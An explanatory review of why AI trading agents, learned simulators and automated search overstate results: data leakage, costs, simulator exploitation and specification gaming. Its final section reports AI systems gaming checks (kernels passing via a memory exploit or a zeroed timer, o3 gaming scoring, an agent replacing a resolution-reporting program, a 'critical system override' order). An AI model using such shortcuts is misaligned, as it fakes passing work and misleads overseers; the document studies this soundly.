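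However, a model that has memorized a period doesn't necessarily profit from it. GPT-5.6 Luna's 20-day forecasts for 2022 were no better when Wang showed it the real company names. Measuring how much leakage adds to a strategy's results requires a trading test, because a memory quiz shows only that leakage is possible.

### Removing the future from the data

The standard remedy for the first three leaks is point-in-time data, which records when each item became available, keeps earlier versions of revised figures, and lists the companies that were in an index on each past date. Wang's benchmark handles uncertain times conservatively, counting a headline with a date but no hour only at the end of that day, but it still uses today's list of companies.

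The program should also give the agent a copy of the data that ends at the moment of decision, so the agent can't look up anything later. Wang tests this by replacing every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then replaying the agent's recorded decisions. If anything the agent sees up to that day differs from the original run, later information was leaking.

The check can miss leaks if it tests the wrong days. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs, 48 in all. When the check used days at fixed points in the period, it missed 12 leaks, including one that gave the agent the next day's return. The agents decided only every fifth day, and in 2026 none of the fixed days was a decision day. When Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms. But this method cannot detect leaks from a list of survivors, which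 stays the same in the randomized copies, or from anything the model learned in training.

Telling an agent not to use data from after a cutoff date is less reliable than removing that data. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents built backtests for a simulated investor from data they found on the Web, with a fixed cutoff date. The agents delivered the strategy the investor wanted in 25 of 120 sessions. Ten of those 25 used data from after the cutoff, and another used information that would not yet have been available at that point in the backtest. None of the other 14 delivered a list of trades that reproduced its reported returns. The investor still approved 23% of all sessions, a figure that includes sessions from a fifth model without tools. These failures may be fixable, since an agent with a lasting memory learned all ten tasks once it received feedback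 from the checks.

Neither kind of data control affects what is in the model's memory. Some benchmarks hide company names and dates so that the model can't recognize the situation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence and reports that models have worked out hidden names and dates from small clues, and that telling a model to ignore its knowledge of later events doesn't work. Hiding names also changes behavior in ways unrelated to memory. In 43 pairs of Wang's runs, agents that saw real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but mainly because their portfolios followed the market more closely.

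A more thorough method is to train a model only on text published before the test period. Ren and colleagues describe such a model, whose forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. This suggests that at least 54% to 62% of the ordinary models' Sharpe ratios did not depend on knowing the future. The share could be higher, because a model trained on less text may simply be weaker. Training a separate model for every test year is expensive.

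### Testing after the training cutoff

The easiest way to avoid the memory problem is to test on days after the model's training data ends. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared how five published trading agents performed before and after that date. All five ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and traded NASDAQ-100 stocks. The market rose 13.79% in the earlier period (April to September 2021) and 13.35% in the later one (July to December 2024). In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

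Memory would produce such a fall, but so would overfitting or a market reaction. Agents overfitted to older data would do worse in any new period, whether it came before or after the training cutoff. The market may also have reacted because other traders had copied the same ideas or large orders had moved prices. That decline would begin when a strategy became public or grew large, regardless of the training cutoff. The comparison of 2021 with 2024 changes all three factors at once, and two periods with similar returns can still suit different strategies.

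*Profit Mirage* adds more direct evidence of memory. GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered 85% to 93% of questions about market events of 2022 and early 2023. When the experimenters altered the news and prices shown to the agents, 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. The second result is weaker evidence, because an agent that favors famous technology stocks regardless of the news would also keep its predictions.

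Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff cannot measure leakage, however many questions the comparison includes. A model legitimately knows more about the months just before its cutoff than about later ones, so its accuracy is lower on later questions even if it has memorized nothing. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which an auditor would normally interpret as leakage.

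Two methods can separate a model's memory of leaked answers from the decline in accuracy that occurs as its knowledge goes out of date. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, which measures leakage because accuracy without leaked answers should change gradually with the date of the question. The second runs another model whose training ended before all the questions and subtracts its decline in accuracy from the first model's. Tests with these methods found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five other models that would have looked suspect in a simple comparison of accuracy before and after the cutoff.

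Both methods can mislead. Ren and colleagues report that the real knowledge cutoffs of 2026 models were three to six months earlier than the stated ones, so there may be no jump at the stated date even if the model remembers everything before its real cutoff. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the leak looks larger than it is. A small jump at the cutoff is also weak evidence about leakage in 2021, which is well within the period covered by GPT-4o's training.

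### Longer tests, and returns from the market itself

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over the two decades from 2004 to 2024. They charged commissions and included companies that had since left the market. First they repeated FinMem's original six-month test, which began in October 2022. FinMem's designers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla. In the repeat, FinMem gained 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with a smaller version of the model. Nguyen and Pham note that the reported 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss when the test ran two months longer and included costs.

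Results were also poor in the long test. On stocks picked at random for each period, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent had a higher average return than buying and holding (14.0% a year against 9.9%) but a lower Sharpe ratio.

Leakage is a poor explanation for these results. The models' training data covered most of those twenty years, so leakage should have helped in the long test as well as the short one. Selective or overfitted testing is a better explanation. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem's designers chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test.

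An agent can also earn money without skill at choosing stocks, by owning some while the market rises. Wang separates skill from market gains with a regression that splits each return into the part explained by the market and three investing styles, and a remainder called alpha. Six small and mid-sized models made 91 runs in three market periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the fall of 2022, and the rise of 2026 up to November 11. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, and the market and styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

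In 2022 every model lost less than the index, but the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks on an average day, so the smaller losses aren't clear evidence of skill. In 2026 no model had an average return above 8.1%, while the index fund gained 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule gained 19.0%. Swapping each stock an agent traded for a random one from the same sector gave about equally good results.

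Nobody had tuned these agents on the three markets, so they had no inflated backtest results that could shrink on new data. They had no measurable edge even in the years their training data covered. A single run is weak evidence, because its alpha had to reach about 14% a year to count as significant, but the average over all the runs rules out a large edge for agents of this kind. Stronger models, or agents with private data, might do better.

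### Costs, crowds and orders that move prices

Many backtests omit costs that would turn a profit into a loss. A strategy that buys and sells once every trading day, and pays 0.1% for the two trades combined, loses about 25 percentage points a year to costs. Xu and colleagues cite a replication of the published system TradingAgents whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs. In Wang's data, a strategy based on the tone of headlines replaced 82% of its top stocks each day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have erased its profit.

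*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 80 studies of trading agents, 47 reported explicit trading costs and 48 some control for survivorship bias. Xu and colleagues applied stricter criteria to 18 studies. None fully documented its trading costs, and none described how it had reconstructed past index membership or handled companies that left the market.

Large orders carry an extra cost per share that rises with their size. Wang's simulator estimates this cost as the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume has an extra cost of 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. An order four times as large has twice the extra cost per share. A strategy can therefore be profitable with a small sum and lose money with a large one, even if nobody copies it.

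Backtests can also mislead when many traders place the same order. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,505 accounts in which AI agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The agents all used the same model, with settings chosen by their owners, and could buy 12 speculative tokens. On March 1, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. A backtest of any one of them would have assumed that the other 1,543 buyers had no effect on the price. Of the 908 agents that bought on a launch day, 82 still held their tokens when Barton and colleagues measured the results, and 89% of those 82 were losing money. The agents' portfolios also became more alike over the three weeks.

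Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, but this is weak evidence of the agents' judgment because trading was expensive. Each purchase and each sale cost 2.3% of the amount traded, so an agent that bought and sold with its whole account ten times would have lost 37% of it even if prices had never moved.

A second group of agents, which traded cryptocurrency futures from June to August 2026, is more informative because most of them used play money at live prices, so their orders couldn't move the market and they couldn't see leaked future prices. The simulation also assumed no slippage (getting a worse price than expected). The group still lost about $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange, though that sample came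 from a leaderboard, which may favor successful traders. Since leakage, price impact and most costs are ruled out, the agents most likely had no edge and took on too much risk.

Showing that copying makes a strategy less profitable is harder. Li, Kim and colleagues mention pairs trading, a bet that two stocks that normally move together will do so again after drifting apart. One study tested it on 40 years of prices, and a later study extended the record to 48 years and found that the profits had declined. Copying could explain this, but so could luck in the original sample. A better test measures profits separately for the period between the end of the original data and publication. Profits that came from luck or leakage in the original sample should already be gone in that period, while readers can start copying the strategy only after publication.

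### Live contests

Live arenas, where agents trade current markets in public, rule out leakage because the outcomes haven't happened yet. Their main weakness is short samples. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that entered one such contest in May 2026. By late June it had gained 13.5% trading Tesla, whose shares had fallen 14.7%, and ranked first. On Bitcoin the same system, using fixed rules instead of language models, lost 5.3% and ranked 13th after an early lead faded. The paper warns against drawing conclusions from any single snapshot of the rankings.

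The Tesla result had a Sharpe ratio of 4.10 over 46 days, or 0.126 years. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1/√0.126, or 2.8, so the result was about one and a half standard errors above zero. The same ratio over several years would be extraordinary. The Tesla result was also the best of all the entries, so selection luck probably raised it.

An advantage of backtests over live contests is that anyone can repeat them. Two of Wang's runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a contest that runs each model once can easily rank them in the wrong order. Entering several copies of each agent would average out the model's randomness, but all the copies would still face the same few weeks of prices. A model released next year can't enter this year's contest.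 Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years of live trading to have a 50% chance of passing a conventional significance test, and by then its owner would probably have replaced the model.

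## How a search turns simulator errors into strategies

A backtest replays real prices, but a physics engine or a world model has to calculate what happens next, and some of its calculations will be wrong. Suppose a simulator assigns values to 1,000 possible actions. It gets 999 of them right, and none of those is worth more than 1. The last action is worthless, but the simulator values it at 5. The average error is only 0.005, yet a search for the highest value will pick the worthless action.

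The average error is the error to expect for an action picked at random, but a search picks the action with the highest simulated value, which is more likely to be one the simulator overvalues. Severely undervaluing one action does much less harm, because the search would ignore that action, which matters only if it was the best one.

Running more simulated trials doesn't expose this kind of error. Fresh random draws reveal when a strategy won by luck, but here every new run returns 5 again. A longer search makes the problem worse. Trying ten of the 1,000 actions at random gives a 1% chance of including the bad one, and trying all 1,000 makes finding it certain. For this reason, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking strategies but unsafe for optimizing them.

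### Softened contact in physics engines

Physics engines have a well-known error of this kind wherever two objects touch. Rigid objects can't overlap, and they push on each other only when they touch, so at any moment either the gap or the force between them must be zero. This rule makes forces change abruptly, which is awkward for numerical optimization. MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research, relaxes the rule, and according to its documentation, people often run the engine inside an optimization loop.

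*Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2026 survey, describes two opposite errors that result. Objects under load sink slightly into each other, and a sliding object can feel a force across a gap. According to the survey, the gap in this family of contact models equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 10 centimeters per second, the gap is 0.1 millimeters. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) reports that researchers have seen MuJoCo produce unphysical motion when objects slip. Other engines make different compromises. For example, Bullet and PhysX use an approximation that biases friction towards certain directions. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared the common methods and found that some of them "can severely widen the reality gap".

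An error of a tenth of a millimeter hardly matters to a walking robot, but it can matter a great deal when a robot fits parts together. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that with soft contact, a simulated part can slide into place where the real part would jam. A search for an insertion strategy may then settle on one that forces the part through.

In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues trained a robot to put pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters of clearance. During each simulated attempt, they sampled 1,000 points in and on the peg and measured how far any of them had sunk into the socket's solid material. They discarded attempts with more than 1 millimeter of overlap and reduced the reward for the others according to the depth of the overlap. With both steps, 85% to 88% of simulated insertions succeeded. With only one or neither, the rate stayed below 40%, even counting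 insertions with deep overlap. The overlap therefore seems to have disrupted the training as well as producing unrealistic successes. The full system, which included several other improvements, succeeded in 83% to 99% of attempts on a real robot, depending on the task, over 600 trials.

Users of an engine may not know how large its errors are. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found only two engines whose papers report how deeply simulated objects overlap, and both papers are about contact accuracy. The paper that introduced Isaac Gym, an engine designed for reinforcement learning, does not mention this overlap.

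### Exploitation as a reversed preference

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states the problem formally. Let T be the true rules for what happens after each action, and T′ the simulator's rules. Let J_T(π) be the average total reward that strategy π earns under T. The simulator is exploitable if there are two strategies, π and π′, such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In the example with 1,000 actions, π′ is the worthless action and π is any action with a value above zero. Even a very accurate simulator is exploitable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair.

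The definition follows an earlier one for reward functions, the formulas that score a strategy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if, with the rules of the world unchanged, one scores π above π′ and the other scores π′ above π. In their example, a robot's owner values three clean rooms equally. If the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom, the points never reverse the owner's preferences, although they sometimes tie where the owner has a preference. If it earns points only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

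Any reversal in the ranking of two strategies that a wrong simulator causes could also come from a wrong reward function, but some reversals caused by a wrong reward function could not come from a wrong simulator. For example, if the reward depends only on which action the robot takes, and each strategy repeats a single action, no simulator error about the consequences of those actions can change the ranking.

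*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves, as its main theorem, that a simulator is exploitable on any large set of strategies unless it ranks them all exactly as they rank in reality, or they all score the same in the simulator or in reality. A strategy can choose actions at random, with a certain probability for each action in each situation. A set is large if it contains at least one such strategy and every strategy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it.

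The proof uses small changes to a strategy's probabilities. If some change raises the real score and lowers the simulated one, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give a reversed pair, two strategies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Otherwise, the two scores rise and fall together for every small change. Each score is a ratio of two polynomials in the probabilities, so if the scores rise and fall together throughout one small region, they rank all strategies identically.

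The theorem also holds for the set of all strategies that score within a small distance of the best, and for the set of strategies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Reversals can therefore occur among strategies that a search might choose, not only among bad ones.

A search through a fixed list of 50 strategies falls outside the theorem, because a list contains no such neighborhoods. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any finite list has an imperfect reward function that treats some unequal strategies as equal but never reverses a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that this result doesn't carry over to simulators. The counterexample has two situations and three strategies. The first strategy earns a reward in both situations, the second in only one and the third in neither. Every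 possible simulator ranks them correctly, so none is imperfect in the way the result requires. This list is safe to search, so the counterexample doesn't show that finite lists are usually exploitable. The conditions that would make a finite list safe are still unknown.

These theorems show that a reversed pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that choosing the wrong strategy would make results much worse. Skalse and colleagues note the same limit in their own result, writing that a hackable reward function is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

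### How errors grow with the number of steps

The simulation lemma, a theorem from 2002, limits how far a strategy's simulated score can differ from its real score. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. Each reward is between 0 and 1, and its weight shrinks by a factor of γ with each step. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, and also the highest possible score. Under the original lemma, the simulated and real scores differ by at most γδh², so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this limit.

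Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a better limit. With the correct reward function, the difference is at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The newer proof tracks how much of the simulator's probability is still correct. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it stays correct at each step, so at least (1 − δ)^t is correct after t steps. With an error of 1% per step, that is about 37% after 100 steps. The older proof kept counting new errors in simulated runs that had already gone wrong. For h = 100 and δ = 5%, it gave a limit of 495, though no score can exceed 100, while the newer proof gives a limit of 83.

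B also limits how much a search can lose by picking the strategy with the highest simulated score. The simulator can overvalue that strategy by at most B and undervalue the one with the highest real score by at most B, so the chosen strategy's real score is at most 2B below the highest. For δ = 1% and a horizon of 10 steps, 2B is about 1.7 out of 10. For 100 steps it is 99.5 out of 100, so the limit allows the search to lose almost the whole possible score.

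*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same limit to define a safe horizon. Suppose that a designer can accept a reversal unless both the real scores and the simulated scores differ by more than ε. In an unacceptable reversal, the two differences add up to more than 2ε. But the simulator can be wrong by at most B about each strategy, so they can't add up to more than 2B. If B is no larger than ε, no unacceptable reversal exists. Solving for the horizon gives

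H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The table uses ε = 1, the most that a strategy can earn in one step.

| Largest error in one step (δ) | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 33 |
| 0.01% | 101 |

The safe horizon is roughly √(ε/δ), so a simulator has to be a hundred times more accurate to be safe over about ten times as many steps.

These results assume a finite number of states and actions, and a correct reward function. Also, δ is a worst case, so one action whose consequences the simulator gets completely wrong raises it to 100%, however accurate the simulator is otherwise. Nobody can measure the worst case for a real robot, whose joints can take infinitely many positions. But only specially constructed examples reach the limit, so the real loss may be much smaller. Extending the results to continuous states, and to agents that can't observe everything,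 remains an open problem.

### Why one-step accuracy misleads

World models are usually accurate one step ahead, because people usually train and test them on single steps. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined how well one-step accuracy predicts accuracy over longer runs. The audit covers the Robotic World Model, a published neural network that simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The network describes the robot with 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed, and 50 times per simulated second it predicts how they will change. Strategies train entirely inside the network in "imagined runs" of 100 steps, or two seconds, where each prediction becomes the input for the next.

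Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and confirmed that it matched the released version exactly. Singh then trained new copies on the 200 seconds of walking data that the designers had released. Some copies learned to predict each step from the recorded state before it, while others learned to predict eight steps in a row from their own outputs.

When predicting one step ahead, the copies trained on recorded states had 10% less error than the others. They had twice as much error at 100 steps and five times as much at 368 steps. After two seconds, their joint angles were off by an average of 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees for the others. When the robot had traveled only 1.5 meters, they misplaced it by 0.84 meters, while the others misplaced it by 0.51 meters. Assuming that the robot would keep its last speed gave an error of 0.45 meters.

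A one-step test gives the network a true state at each step, so it doesn't measure how the network responds to its own errors. Singh found that copies trained on recorded states amplified small errors, whereas copies trained on eight or more of their own steps damped them. Amplification can't fully explain inaccurate predictions, because the network that the designers released also amplified small errors but predicted accurately. The designers had trained it on far more data.

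The same test can hide damage to a network. Singh removed 30% of a network's weights to make it smaller. One step ahead, the smaller network kept 90% of the original's advantage over a forecast of no change, but at 100 steps it kept only 39%. At 368 steps it was worse than that forecast.

### Training on data without a fall

Singh next trained walking strategies inside several versions of the network and tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The robot fell in only 1 of 80 test episodes when it used the designers' own strategy, so it was able to walk in that model. It fell in all 80 when it used strategies from three of the rebuilt networks.

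Their simulated scores ranged from 3.8 to 5.1. A strategy trained in the released network scored only 2.1 but fell in just 10% of its test episodes. Each strategy was scored in a different network, so this isn't strictly a reversed pair, but anyone choosing by simulated score would have chosen a strategy with which the robot always fell.

The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls, so the rebuilt networks were never trained on one. At most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh supplied the true states leading up to a fall, the networks predicted it in at most 12% of cases. The strategies could therefore move in ways that would topple a robot without losing any reward. These strategies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the designers' strategy did. Testing the networks on held-out recordings didn't reveal the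 problem, because those recordings also contained only successful walking.

Singh then generated 6 million steps of broader data in MuJoCo, including data from failed strategies, and trained new networks from scratch. One of them predicted the robot's motion better than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when Singh ran the designers' strategy inside it, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released network. This is weak evidence about the value of more data, because Singh later found that the training had scaled the inputs badly and used only about a fifth of the data.

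In the last experiment, Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead. But strategies trained in 13 of them failed, meaning that most scored below 0.15 on a measure of how well the robot followed walking commands. The designers' strategy scored 0.94, and standing still scored 0.07. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates to the network were enough to cause failure.

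However, only two of the 18 copies became more accurate at 100 steps, the length of the imagined runs. The experiment therefore shows that short-range accuracy is a poor guide, but not that accuracy over the full run is irrelevant. The three networks with the lowest one-step error all failed. The rank correlation between 100-step accuracy and walking was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the two are related.

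Running the designers' strategy inside each network ranked the networks much better, with correlations of about 0.8 for two measures. This test may only reflect how far each copy had moved from the released network, since all the copies were derived from it. It also requires a strategy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

### An uncertainty estimate with the wrong scale

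A common defense against exploitation is to penalize strategies for entering situations where the simulator's predictions are unreliable. The released network makes five predictions at each step, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when they disagree. Singh found that disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error at 100 steps.

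The estimate was far too small. If it were accurate, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. One reason is that the five networks making the predictions share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The estimate was 6.6 times too small at one step and 31 times too small at 100 steps. Because this factor grows during the run, a designer can't correct for it with a single larger penalty, as they could if it were constant.

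A penalty that is too large causes a different failure. In the network trained on 6 million steps, the predictions differed from one another so much that the penalty for walking exceeded the reward. The strategy learned to end its imagined episodes immediately, and the length of these episodes fell from 228 steps to 1.

This may also explain why so many of the 18 copies produced failing strategies. Disagreement rose in every copy except those with only five updates on walking data. That rise would make walking less rewarding even if the strategies exploited no errors. Singh hasn't tested this explanation. The evidence for exploitation is stronger for the three rebuilt networks, which had no penalty for disagreement and almost never predicted the falls.

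The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh ran nothing on hardware. The stand-in for reality was another simulator, MuJoCo, which softens contacts. The strategies were also undertrained because the laptop allowed only a short training run. Later strategies from the released network fell in about a third of their episodes. An undertrained strategy might well fall, but that doesn't explain why the networks failed to predict the falls.

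### Correcting the simulator where the search goes

Several teams try to make exploitation less likely, for example by training a simulator against an adversary or by shortening the imagined runs. *WoVR* (2026), a method for training robot strategies in a world model that generates video, starts many runs near the decisive moments of a task, such as contact with an object. When runs start at the beginning of the task, errors accumulate, and the model may eventually show a success that would have been a failure in reality. Training then reinforces the actions that led to it. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the influence of the parts of a run where the model's predictions appear least reliable.

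Neither method removes the underlying errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner controlled a robot arm that had to move cubes. Its world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search would only have found such grasps more often, so the team corrected the model. They ran the planner in the actual task, trained the world model on its attempts, including the failures, and then retrained the planner.

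The success rate on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The reported result for each model comes from the better of two rounds, chosen on separate validation tasks.

Singh's 18 copies also received new data, but most of it came from the designers' successful strategy, not from the strategies that had exploited the network. This difference could explain the opposite results, though some of Singh's copies trained on a mixture of data and most of those failed too. The planner's attempts give the world model data from the places the search has just explored. After retraining, the search may go somewhere else, and the team could not say when exploitation would return.

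## Specification gaming: high scores that miss the aim

A more accurate simulator rules out strategies that depend on impossible events, such as a cube attaching itself to a robot arm after a missed grasp, but it doesn't rule out strategies that work the same way in reality and still aren't what the designer wanted.

### Bug, gap or discovery

A search that returns something strange may have used a bug in the simulated world, used a gap in the score, or found a good solution that nobody expected. Two questions usually tell these apart:

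1. Would the same actions have the same effects in reality? If not, the simulator is wrong.
2. If they would, would the designer accept the strategy after seeing exactly how it earns its score? If not, the strategy is gaming the specification. If so, it is a discovery, however odd it looks.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of flawed scores, simulator bugs and useful discoveries from people who run simulated evolution. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed, and some grew tall and rigid and fell over, moving fast on the way down. A real tower would fall the same way, so the flaw was in the score rather than the simulator. Other creatures exploited a simulator bug by twitching small body parts, which built up errors in the calculation of motion and let them swim at unrealistic speeds. Antoine Cully and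 colleagues wanted gaits that a six-legged robot could use after damage, and they assumed that walking with no foot contact was impossible. Their search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a useful discovery because a real robot with broken feet could walk that way.

One search can produce both strategies that would work in reality and strategies that exploit the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. Nobody had planned these strategies, but they would work in a real room. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even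 when they weren't standing on the floor, and the box moved with them.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of specification gaming examples since 2018. In one entry, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned points for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. The list shows how varied these failures are, but not how common they are, because few people write up searches that worked as intended.

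Whether a high-scoring strategy meets the aim depends on what live use will be like. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. In one puzzle, a program had to find a $110 prize behind one of three doors by asking two yes-or-no questions of guards who lie or tell the truth by fixed rules. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The program that earned $110 every time announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

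This strategy exploited a bug in the simulation, because guards who followed their rules would have ignored the order. If the real guards were the same cheap models as the simulated ones, the strategy would work on them too, and only the designer could say whether it was acceptable.

### Searches against an automatic checker

In mathematics, the "simulator" is often just a program that computes a score. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that scores highly on a certain integral. Their evaluator estimated the integral numerically from a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score.

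*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a similar problem with the same system. The goal was to find a quantity, computed from the geometry, that shows a procedure making progress at every step. Some early programs used the number of objects the procedure had created so far, which goes up whether or not the geometry gets simpler.

The best-known correction concerns CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its new system wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders couldn't verify the gains, and the company admitted that its system had sometimes avoided the correctness check through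 a memory exploit. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created a common set of kernel-writing tasks, explains how one such exploit works. The checker runs the standard code, then the new kernel, and reads both answers from the same region of memory, so a kernel that does nothing passes because the correct answer is still there.

The company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports results from a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had known loopholes. Some individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Part of the difference between the averages may reflect real speedups, since some flawed KernelBench tasks compare new kernels with needlessly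 slow code, which a kernel can legitimately outperform.

What a coding agent can get away with differs from what it does unprompted. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3, unprompted, gamed the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study the problem, also recorded explicit cases of gaming by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

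Zhong and colleagues told three leading models of early 2026 to find shortcuts through 1,968 computer tasks without seeing the checking code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One of these tasks was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The agent could pass by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

The 16% is roughly a minimum for the share of tasks with a usable gap, since more attempts or stronger models could only raise it. It is not a cheating rate, because the models were following instructions. A language model classified each success as a shortcut or a legitimate solution. A manual review of the first 49 tasks it flagged found no mistakes.

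### Why a holdout doesn't help

All 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench use the same program to run and time a kernel. The original version read the time from an ordinary Python function. A submission could replace that function with one that always returned zero, which made the recorded speedup infinite.

If a team kept 50 of the tasks out of the search, the winning submission would still get an infinite speedup on them. A holdout uses different tasks, so it can reveal a score that came from luck or from peculiarities of particular tasks. But it uses the same scoring method, so a scoring error raises the search and holdout scores equally. An agent that saves its methods in skill files can also deliberately reuse the shortcut on new tasks.

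Hidden tests do catch narrower gaming, such as a program that has stored the expected answers, if they vary something the search held constant. Lange and colleagues tested kernels on input sizes that the search had never used. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their advantage, while those for a more complex one kept it. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that tile a square grid with as few rectangles as possible, and scored them only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36. One program was optimal for all of those sizes but erratic for others, a flaw that testing more perfect squares would not have revealed.

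### Checks that can catch it

An independent measure of the aim uses a method that the strategy can't influence. For a kernel, that could mean installing it in a real application and timing the application with a clock on another machine. For a support agent that earns points for closed tickets, it could mean phoning some customers. If the agent closes 5% of its tickets without helping, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is only 1%, the chance is 45%. The team should also keep this measure out of the search, or the search will start selecting for strategies that get around it.

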